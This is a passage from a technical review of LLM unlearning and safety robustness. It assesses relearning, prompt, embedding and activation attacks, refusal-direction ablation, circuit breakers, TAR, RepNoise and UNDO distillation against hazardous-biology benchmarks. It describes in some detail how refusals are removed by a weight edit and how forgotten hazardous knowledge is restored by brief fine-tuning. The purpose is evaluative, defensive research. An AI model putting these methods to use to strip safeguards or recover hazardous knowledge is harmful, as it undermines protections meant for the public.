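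| Run on Yi-6B | Forget set: original → unlearned → relearned | Retain set: original → unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small updates | 78.9% → 16.8% → 80.8% | 65.5% → 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, updates ten times larger | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Gradient difference on selected weights | 78.9% → 37.8% → 46.9% | 65.5% → 55.9% → 58.3% |

In the two gradient ascent runs, the relearning data was the forget set itself, so the return to 80.8% could partly be new learning. The retain set is better evidence because accuracy on it rose from 14.4% to 65.2%, even though the relearning data included none of it. Unlearning with small updates had evidently disabled the model without erasing much. With larger updates, the forgetting lasted only because the model no longer worked at all.

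The two models differed internally before any relearning, although both looked ruined from their answers. Xu and colleagues measured how far each model's average activations on the forget set had drifted from those of the original model. The drift was about 133 units in the model that never recovered and about 10 in the one that did.

The run on selected weights comes closest to the ideal, and the researchers call its forgetting "seemingly irreversible". But its test was easier because the relearning data came only from the retain set, whereas in their main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The model also scored about seven points below the original on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

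A model damaged by unlearning can appear to resist relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten questions. Versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little, so a tester who looked only at the gain would have ranked them as the safest. Versions that unlearning had barely changed also gained little, because they had lost almost nothing.

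### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many of these tests overstate what unlearned models retain. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model released before the data set of fictional authors existed, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The model could not have known about them, so the questions must share patterns that help with guessing.

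This is a serious problem for tests that lack a never-trained comparison model, but it affects the strongest results less. Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never seen the random birthdays, and Siddiqui and colleagues had a retrained classifier for comparison. Deeb and Roger could not run the same check on WMDP because no version of Llama 3 has been trained without that knowledge, so their WMDP result depends on how well they removed the overlaps.

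The effect of very short relearning attacks is also hard to explain as the model learning the answers again. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and others on a model that scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on only five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. Those examples were unrelated to the test and could hardly have contained the answers to its more than a thousand biology questions.

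The results also depend on the format of the test. A multiple-choice test can be scored using the probability of the letters A to D or of the answers' full text. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks restored the original accuracy on WMDP-Bio under letter scoring but not under full-text scoring, particularly for NPO. Similarly, Hu and colleagues restored a model's multiple-choice answers after RMU, but not its ability to complete sentences on the same material.

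How much the multiple-choice format matters depends on what the test is meant to establish. If a model picks the right letter far more often than chance, on facts that nobody could guess, its weights must contain information about those facts, so unlearning did not remove it. But an attacker usually wants an explanation, and gains much less if the model can only be made to choose among four supplied answers.

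### The same models under prompt attacks

Prompting is a weaker test than fine-tuning, but many unlearned models fail it too. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four fine-tuning-based unlearning methods that performed well on direct questions. Attacks that put the question into a role-play succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and attacks that rephrased it succeeded about 70% of the time.

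*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, using prompts with worked examples, rephrasings, translations and irrelevant filler text. Before unlearning, the model scored 66.5%. After unlearning with ELM, it scored about 30%, but adding filler text in another language raised this to 57.3%. None of the prompts made much difference to the RMU model's score. Small classifiers trained to read the right answer from that model's activations also recovered nothing useful.

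Even so, only 40% of the RMU model's answers were one of the four permitted letters, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues counted each invalid answer as a guess worth 25%, for an overall score of about 31%. The valid answers were right well above chance, which suggests that the model still revealed some knowledge, though it may also have given valid answers mostly to easier questions. Deeb and Roger had already noted in 2024 that handwritten jailbreaks could extract harmful information from RMU models.

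RMU protects against a user who can only send ordinary prompts, but offers almost no protection against someone who can fine-tune the model on five harmless examples. The knowledge is therefore hard to find by the comparison definition, though a developer who looked only at the prompt tests could easily conclude that it was absent.

A successful prompt attack can be misleading in its own way. In an *optimized* prompt attack, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information such a string could hold. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, 100 tokens can encode

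100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

One earlier attack of this kind reached about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 four-option questions. By one estimate, specifying that many answers takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, so the string used in the attack could in principle have contained them.

This calculation gives the string's capacity, not its actual contents. The attackers had optimized the string on fewer than ten questions, so they had no direct way to put the other answers into it. Feng and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which they overtrained a small Llama model on the test questions, optimized a string on that model, and put the string before the questions they gave to the original version. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the overtrained model, and it may also have helped the original use knowledge it already had.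 To tell these effects apart, a tester would have to try the string on a model that had never learned the material.

### Defenses that slow down relearning

Some defenses are designed to resist relearning attacks. *Tampering attack resistance* (TAR) simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model is still uncertain about its answers after that fine-tuning. *Representation noising* (RepNoise) makes a model's activations on harmful text resemble noise in many layers. A model trained with either defense could pass a relearning test while still retaining its knowledge.

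Deeb and Roger checked this with a model supplied by the developers of RepNoise. When they searched extensively over learning rates and training lengths, retraining reached the same accuracy on this model as on the original. They did not attack TAR themselves, but its developers had already shown that it fails against LoRA, a common, low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that, on image classifiers, adding TAR to the unlearning methods they tested it with did not make those methods more resistant.

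The speed of relearning can change without any change in what the model computes. In many language models, each layer compares tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Scaling up the weights behind one set and scaling down the weights behind the other by the same factor leaves every product unchanged. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) applied this rescaling to an unlearned version of BERT, an older Google language model. The rescaled model had the same outputs and measured activations, but relearning took 25 steps instead of 280.

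That comparison used one random seed and one simple training algorithm, and other algorithms may be less sensitive to scale. It still shows that the number of relearning steps does not directly measure how much knowledge is left. It also suggests a weakness in defenses that rely on making fine-tuning slow, because anyone who has the weights can rescale them before attacking.

A tester can partly guard against this problem by checking whether the fine-tuning worked at all. If the model has not learned the 628 facts in the retraining data, its failure on the other 157 is weak evidence about what it contains. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds that testers should check whether the model can learn harmless new tasks while the target knowledge stays forgotten, because a defense can preserve a model's current abilities and still leave it unable to learn new ones.

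### Newer methods that resist relearning

Several recent methods do much better on these tests. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, start from the idea that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers" that block knowledge stored elsewhere. Their method, KUnBR, first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then finds the groups of layers where the forget set produces the largest gradients, which the paper treats as a sign of stored knowledge. It moves each of these groups into a copy of the original model, freezes everything else, and continues unlearning. Because the other layers can no longer block the knowledge, unlearning has to change the group itself.

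They used the test that Deeb and Roger had designed. On the reduced version of WMDP, Llama 3 8B scored 65.6% before unlearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 30.5% | 62.4% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| NPO | 35.6% | 58.4% |
| KUnBR | 29.2% | 38.8% |

This is a large improvement, but 38.8% is still about a third of the way from guessing to the original score. The advantage also varied. With a different model, Zephyr 7B, KUnBR ended at 47.1% on the random birthdays and plain gradient difference at 46.5%.

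Scores after retraining are easier to compare if the models had forgotten equally well beforehand. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saved its models after every pass of unlearning, attacked each saved copy, and compared copies with the same level of forgetting before the attack. Its method acts on minor components of the activations, which are directions in which the activations normally vary little. Adding this method consistently lowered accuracy after the attack on both data sets in the comparison.

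*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that accuracy on forgotten material changed by less than one percentage point after repeated sampling, prompt attacks and further fine-tuning. The method uses a detector to recognize forbidden material while the model is running. This may suit a hosted service, but an attacker with the weights could run the model without the detector. The results therefore do not show that the knowledge was removed from the weights.

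*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports the result closest to the comparison definition. Its method updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas ordinary training algorithms adjust every number separately. The relearning attack fine-tuned the unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set, and the test measured how easily a short opening would make them reproduce the rest of an answer. When combined with NPO, the new method stayed close to a model trained only on the retain set throughout the attack.

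Under that attack and budget, the forgotten answers were nearly as hard to recover as if the model had never learned them. But the attack was fairly mild, and RepNoise also looked secure until testers searched more widely over learning rates. The result would therefore be more convincing if it held up in tests with a similar search, more of the forget set, and questions in other formats.

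## What attacks on activations reveal

A relearning test can teach a model knowledge as well as restore it, but a latent-space attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters only the embeddings or activations. If forgotten knowledge then appears, it must have come from the weights in some of these attacks. In others, it could have come from the alteration itself, which can carry a surprising amount of information.

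### Why activations can show what prompts miss

In an embedding attack, the tester adds a few vectors to an ordinary prompt, and a program adjusts them until the model starts its reply in a chosen way. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) distinguishes *individual* attacks, which fit new vectors to each request, from *universal* attacks, which fit one set of vectors to all the requests.

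Searching for an attack on embeddings or activations is easier than searching for a prompt. A program has to swap whole tokens in a prompt, but it can change an embedding slightly in any direction and calculate which direction helps the attack most. In Che and colleagues' experiments, one widely used prompt search took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes through the model. An attack on embeddings or activations took 600 forward passes, plus 600 backward passes to calculate the adjustments.

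A prompt can affect a model's reply only through the activations it causes. So a model that withstood every change to its activations up to a certain size would also withstand every prompt whose effect stays within that size, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. But a model that withstands every prompt could still fail when its activations are changed directly, because the activations that bring out a behavior may not correspond to any text. In that case, anyone relying on the attack would overestimate the danger from users of a hosted model.

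Ordinary refusal training offers very little resistance to these attacks. Schwinn and colleagues optimized universal attacks on half of a set of harmful requests and tested them on the other half. For all four open models, the attacks succeeded on close to 100% of the unseen requests, where success meant that at least one of several answers contained no stock refusal phrase. This is a lenient standard.

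### The refusal direction

Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests than to answer them, either by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals or by rewarding refusals over answers. Work on activations has shown that these refusals depend on only a small part of the model's computation.

A model's activations at one position can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these arrows over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this at different layers and positions and kept the difference that controlled refusal best. This difference is the *refusal direction*, and a single number describes how far any activation points along it.

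In 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, removing a single direction from the activations throughout the network stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One Google model refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Someone who has the weights can make the change permanent with a small edit, without any fine-tuning or examples of harmful answers. Three edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of 159 HarmBench requests. Three edited Llama 2 models did so for 61% to 80% of the requests, but for only 4% to 23% when the requests came after Meta's default instructions, which an attacker with the weights can leave out.

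This is strong evidence that refusal training leaves abilities in place. The edit only removes one component of the activations, and the researchers found that component using requests alone. The procedure therefore could not have supplied the answers, which must come from what the model already contained. But the HarmBench classifier does not check whether a technical answer is correct, and many of the requests need no special knowledge, such as Arditi and colleagues' example of a defamatory article about a president.

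Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes 2025 experiments by Wollschläger and others in which whole families of directions, which it calls cones, could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and declining a task the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Erasing a direction left other refusal components behind. One direction is therefore enough to turn off most refusals in many models, but it is only part of how they represent refusal.

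### Recognizing harm without refusing

A jailbreak might work by keeping the model from recognizing that a request is harmful, or by keeping it from refusing even when it does recognize the harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply.

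When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had accepted. The activations followed the content of the request at the first position and the model's decision at the second.

To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, the model generally still answered "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its harmfulness signal almost unchanged, so that attack evidently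 changed the model's response to harm more than its recognition of it.

The same seems to hold in longer conversations, where an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) followed three such attacks on three open models. The harmfulness signal became clearer as the conversation went on, and it was only weakly aligned with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. They did not alter the activations to test their effect, so the result is a correlation.

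How much the model "recognizes" is less clear. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed the separation in 15 models, using requests that some models refused and others answered. They also tested the harmfulness signal as a detector on 2,248 reworded requests, some harmful but made to look innocent and others harmless but made to look alarming. At the same rate of false alarms, Zhao and colleagues' detector caught 23% of the harmful requests, while a typical model refused 32% on its own. A simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in the prompt ranked the requests better than the detector in every model.

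Reading the activations just before the reply caught 44%, but that signal mostly follows the model's decision. Part of the gain also came from refusals that the researchers' automatic check missed because the refusals didn't contain a standard phrase. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the check had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. So the separation between harm and refusal looks real, but the harm signal may reflect little more than the wording of the request.

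### Circuit breaking

Refusal training leaves a harmful answer available once something gets past the refusal. *Circuit breaking* targets the activations that occur while a model processes harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model to minimize

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x_harm), h₀(x_harm))) + c₂ · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖

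As in RMU, h is the activations of the model being trained and h₀ those of the original model. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term is smallest when the activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. The second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. RMU pushes activations toward one random direction, whereas here any direction at right angles to the original will do. During training, c₁ falls and c₂ rises.

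In models already trained to refuse, a harmful request activates the refusal instead of the harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers with the requests removed. A circuit-broken model that starts a harmful answer typically lapses into incoherent text.

In the original results on Llama 3 8B, the average success rate over nine attacks and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's score on a conversation test fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The success rate of embedding attacks fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. Zou and colleagues described the aim as removing models' "ability to produce harmful outputs", which would be close to absence.

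Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with embedding attacks on both published circuit-broken models, up from 9.6% and 15.7% in the first evaluation. On Llama 3 8B, a better search raised the rate to 51.7% without extra computation, and judging 20 answers per request, taken from different stages of the search, brought it to 100%. The low rate in the first evaluation therefore reflected a weak attack. Schwinn and Geisler's attack targets only the opening of a reply, and the model writes the rest by itself, so the harmful continuations suggest that the model still had the ability to produce them.

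### Latent adversarial training

*Latent adversarial training* uses latent-space attacks as practice. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) credits the idea to posts that Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn wrote between 2019 and 2022. In general form, the training solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + δ) ]

During training, an attack algorithm searches for the change to the model's activations, within a size limit, that most increases the loss. The loss is low when the model behaves as the developer wants, for example by refusing. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. The method's main appeal for dealing with unknown jailbreaks and backdoors is that no one has to find the prompts that would cause similar activations.

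Latent adversarial training can make a model refuse under a wider range of conditions without removing any of its knowledge. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B to see how the training changed the refusal direction. After the training, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, up from about 54% in the ordinary chat model. They had expected the training to spread refusal over more directions.

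That made the refusal direction a better target. After each model's own refusal direction was erased, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the ordinary chat model refused 20.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. A third version, trained against changes to embeddings only, refused 38.1%. The direction taken from the model with latent adversarial training was also the most effective for attacking the other two.

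*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that trains a model against this attack by simulating the removal of refusal features. The simulation concentrates on the parts of the activations that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Because such training makes a model refuse too often, the method also shifts the activations of harmless requests that sound harmful at run time. An attacker with the weights could leave out this second step, but that would not make the model more dangerous, because the step exists to reduce refusals of harmless requests.

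### Eleven attacks on unlearned models

Che and colleagues tested these defenses together with unlearning methods, which makes the scores easier to compare. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight copies of the model during each run. They also included one model that TAR's developers had published, for a total of 65 models.

Each model was tested with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. Three prompt attacks searched for strings automatically, one used another language model to write prompts, and one was handwritten. Two tampering attacks altered embeddings or activations, one deleted the least important 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model on different data or in different ways. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best copy from each method, where guessing scores 0.25. The last column gives scores on a test of fluent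 conversation, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
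| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

ELM trains a model to imitate someone without the knowledge, and PB&J projects activations in a way that damages performance on the forget set. Before any attack, circuit breaking scored best on a measure that subtracts lost general ability from the amount forgotten. The best prompt attack on it recovered only 7% of the gap between guessing and the original model's score, while the best tampering attack recovered 91%. ELM was easier to attack with prompts, and tampering fully restored its score to the original model's level.

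The knowledge in these models was hard to find by the comparison definition. TAR is the only possible exception, but its conversation score shows that it could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance is of little use. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help in this test, where the combined method scored higher than plain RMU both before and after the attacks.

The tampering column does not show what attacks on activations alone could recover. Fine-tuning attacks were the most effective group, and they restored more than 30 percentage points against every method that kept the model useful. Che and colleagues say these attacks used at most 16 updates, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50. A single update on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is too little training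 to have taught the model the answers.

WMDP-Bio is also a limited test of defenses based on refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) finds that requiring models to answer with a letter makes them less likely to refuse WMDP questions. A model with a high score can therefore pick out the right answers, but it might still refuse an open question on the subject.

### Forecasting prompts nobody has tried

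For every model, Che and colleagues listed how much each of the 11 attacks had raised the model's score. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of the 11 numbers that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured 89% of those differences, and the first mainly separated fine-tuning on biology from the other attacks. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses, describing the results would have taken many more combinations.

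This suggests that a tester can learn about one attack by trying others. However, all 65 models came from the same original, and most were successive copies from the same eight runs, so the 89% might be lower for a more varied collection.

Attacks on activations are useful for forecasting how a model will do against future prompts. Attacking embeddings or activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology gave something closer to an upper limit. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of its two forms raised the score at least as much as the best prompt attack did.

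To make the test harder, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, and only those for deleting weights and for unrelated fine-tuning remained clear. On a different biology test from the same institute, most tampering attacks were poor predictors of which models would do well, so the forecasts generalize better to new attacks than to new questions.

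Tampering also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the predictions used four prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Including tampering did not help predict the average result of prompt attacks. The upper limit from tampering is also loose. For circuit breaking, it was 0.66, while the strongest known prompt attack reached 0.28. A developer would learn that the knowledge was still there, but not whether any user was likely to reach it.

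The researchers repeated the exercise for jailbreaks on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight had been trained to refuse, and the ninth had been fine-tuned to comply with everything. Attacks succeeded against all eight, and the most effective were fine-tuning and Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads over several messages. On each of the eight, fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks.

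Three combinations explained 96% of the differences here, but that is less impressive with only nine models. Tampering correlated well with Cascade but showed no clear correlation with the five prompt attacks. Nine models are too few to settle whether the forecasting method works for refusals.

### Text from a model that never learned it

Text recovered by an attack does not always come from the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran a separate embedding attack on each question in a set about fictional authors. A program adjusted added vectors, or *soft tokens*, until the model gave the exact answer the researchers had specified. They measured the average number of vectors this took.

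| Model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No difference was statistically significant. With a longer search, one or two vectors were enough to recover every answer. The attack recovered the answers just as easily from a model that had never learned them, so an auditor who attacked only the unlearned models would have recovered all the forgotten answers and concluded without good evidence that unlearning had failed.

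Chen and colleagues then asked for strings of random characters, which no model could have seen in training. One added vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. The amount of information in the vectors makes this unsurprising. An embedding in either model has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 65,536 bits. A string of 150 characters drawn from the 94 they used contains

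150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983 bits

The program that adjusts the vector is given the target text and can encode it in the vector, so the model only has to decode it. Surjectivity implies that an attacker with enough control over the embeddings can do much the same.

These results do not show that the unlearning worked, because the attack could not detect knowledge even when it was there. It needed about as many vectors for models that certainly contained knowledge of the authors as for models that did not. In a separate experiment, a model that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter revealed everything when researchers asked handwritten paraphrases of the questions in the usual chat format.

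### Controls that make the attack informative

In a useful test, the attack is optimized without using the answers. Schwinn and colleagues optimized their attacks on unlearned models toward response openings that contained no part of the answer, such as "Sure, the answer is".

Making an attack universal further reduces the risk that the attack itself supplies the answers, because one set of vectors has to work for many questions. But a single vector can hold the answers to every question in WMDP-Bio, at two bits per question, so the test also has to use questions that played no part in the search. To guard against stored answers, Che and colleagues made all their attacks universal, and fitted the ones that did not involve fine-tuning to 64 questions kept out of the test. The answers to those 64 questions amount to 128 bits and give very little information about the rest. In a similar check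 by Schwinn and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 28.6% of unseen questions and 30.9% of those used in the search. If the vectors had mainly stored answers, the success rate on unseen questions should have been much lower.

Even then, the vectors might have made the model better at guessing, for instance by steering it toward the kind of option that test writers tend to make correct. Prompt attacks raised the original Llama 3 model's score from 0.70 to 0.75, so not every gain under attack is recovered knowledge. A never-trained comparison model would show how much guessing can improve, but the tester would have to run a separate search on it with the same budget, because the vectors that work best on one model may do nothing for another.

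Suppose a universal attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy on unseen questions from 26% to 60%, and the same effort raises a never-trained model's accuracy from 25% to 35%. Better guessing can explain about ten points of the unlearned model's gain. The 25-point gap that remains between the two models is good evidence that the unlearned model retained knowledge.

If both models stayed near 25%, the tester would still need to check that the attack can detect knowledge by running it on a password-locked model. Without this check, a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the search was poor, as it was in the first evaluation of circuit breaking.

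Like Deeb and Roger in their WMDP test, Che and colleagues had no comparison model that had never been trained on the relevant text, so their attacks on activations cannot fully separate recovered knowledge from better guessing. Separating the two requires pretraining a model without that text.

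## Starting from weights that never held the knowledge

An unlearned model would pass every test of its outputs if its predictions exactly matched those of a comparison model never trained on the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues built two small models that came very close to such a match. Fine-tuning quickly restored the ability in the model that had started from weights that held it, while the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the comparison model did.

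### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues first trained a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. Korean was the ability to remove. They trained a comparison model of the same design on only the English half. They then trained two *students* to copy the comparison model's predictions on both languages. One student was the first model, which knew Korean, and the other was a new network with random weights.

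The training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ_i P(i) · log [ P(i) / Q(i) ]

P(i) is the probability that the comparison model assigns to token i coming next, and Q(i) is the student's probability for the same token. The sum is zero only if the two probabilities are equal for every token. It fell nearly to zero for both students, so both became almost exactly as bad at predicting Korean as a model that had never trained on it.

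All three models then went through 500 steps of fine-tuning on Korean text at several learning rates. At every learning rate, the student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the other two models learned it. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which the models kept addition and subtraction but had to lose multiplication and division.

A tester who saw only the outputs could not have told which student still had its Korean. This is a problem for the usual standard of unlearning, because two models can meet it in every prediction a tester checks and still differ greatly in how hard it is to restore the behavior. They can differ because fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, and that direction depends on how the weights produce the outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

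Relearning speed can depend on things other than knowledge. Rescaling a model's weights, for example, can speed up relearning without changing the outputs. A simple difference in scale should matter less when testers try several learning rates, though, and the gap in these experiments appeared at all of them. The student that had known Korean had also trained on more text and on a second language, which might have made it quicker to learn anything. Fine-tuning all three models on a language that none of them had seen would test this explanation.

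The result fits an earlier account of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and others, who proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and further fine-tuning on a suitable task can revive the hidden ability with few examples. On this view, the first student learned to imitate a model without Korean but kept most of what it had used to process Korean. The wrapper may be a small change spread over many weights rather than a separate part of the network.

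The picture describes typical fine-tuning, not every possible run. The heaviest fine-tuning in the experiments by Arora and colleagues did seem to destroy knowledge.

### Distillation into a fresh network

*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, to copy the predictions of another, the *teacher*. Developers already use it to make smaller models that take less computation to run. Lee and colleagues saw that it could also separate a model's behavior from abilities it has but doesn't show. A student that starts with random weights learns about the unwanted ability only from the teacher's predictions, so if the teacher has the ability but no longer shows it, the student has little to learn it from.

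In practice a developer has no perfect comparison model to use as the teacher, so the researchers used unlearned models instead. They produced these with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads forget-set text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network of the same design. The distilled models relearned more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases their relearning curves came close to that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

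The improvement was smallest for RMU in the arithmetic experiment, probably because the teacher was worse. After unlearning with MaxEnt, the teacher solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. After RMU, it solved 62% and 6.8%, and a student trained to copy the teacher can learn the multiplication and division that the teacher still does correctly.

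Distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering, which requires a developer to classify the whole training set. In these experiments, the unlearning step used labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation step used unlabeled text. But distilling into a randomly initialized network means training a model from scratch a second time.

### Damaging the weights only partway

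To reduce that cost, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues define the damaged weights as

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned weights and N for random numbers of the kind that developers use to start a new network. α sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the result is a fresh network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size.

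α had much more effect than β. Shrinking all the weights without adding any noise could also work, which suggests that what matters is damaging the whole network.

The researchers scored robustness on a scale set by two other models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is each model's performance on the unwanted task after a relearning attack. A score of 0 means UNDO did no better than unlearning alone, and 1 means it matched perfect filtering. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent on repair. For arithmetic, useful gains began only when α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched perfect filtering using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

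The compute figure behind that saving counts training steps, so it leaves out the compute used to run the teacher during distillation. The repair also stopped once the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the tasks it was supposed to keep, so part of the saving may come from accepting a slightly weaker model.

The experiments were also far from normal practice. Korean made up half of the training text, whereas hazardous biology is a tiny part of an ordinary training set and overlaps with harmless biology. The most realistic test used the WMDP questions and Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

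Lee and colleagues attribute this weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. That is plausible, but a longer run would have to confirm it. The student's slower relearning is a useful gain, but the student also kept three-quarters of every weight from the network that held the knowledge, because they set α to 0.25 and β to 0.

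### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues kept the unwanted text out of pretraining instead. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed documents close to the subject matter of WMDP-Bio from the training data.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and removes those it rates as too close to the target subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

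Most of the filtering in the experiments was cruder than this. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter used the classifier only in the last phase of training, about a tenth of the tokens. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than miss something.

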